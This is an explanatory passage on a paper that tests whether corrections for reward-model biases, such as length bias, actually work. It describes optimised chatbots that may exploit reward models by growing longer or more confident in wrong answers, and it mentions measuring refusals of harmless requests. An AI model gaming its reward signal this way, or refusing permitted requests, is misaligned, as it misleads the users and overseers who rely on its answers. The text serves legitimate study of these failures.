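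Even a test that only picks the best of several answers can reveal a problem with a correction. The researchers re-examined a published correction that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. Across five reward models, it reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled answers to many prompts. But reward models are used to choose among answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. When the researchers used each model to pick the best of 64 answers, the correction made the choices worse for two models, better for two and about the same for one. All the differences were under two percentage points.

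The paper also surveys 30 published works on reducing reward model biases. Five show a loss of quality in at least one setting, though two of these show it only in the researchers' own re-evaluation. Twelve report better answers after optimisation but do not measure enough other attributes to rule out a new bias. The other thirteen do not isolate or measure the correction's effect on quality after optimisation. None measure confidence in the optimised answers.

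Kim and colleagues' method and Crome are both among the twelve. A later version of the Crome paper does report training a chatbot, with a length-adjusted win rate of 59.9%, compared with 52.4% under an ordinary reward model. Apart from task performance, that version reports only the length of the optimised answers and how often those answers refused harmless requests. Both corrections may have worked as intended, but a chatbot that had also become more confident in its wrong answers could have produced the same results.
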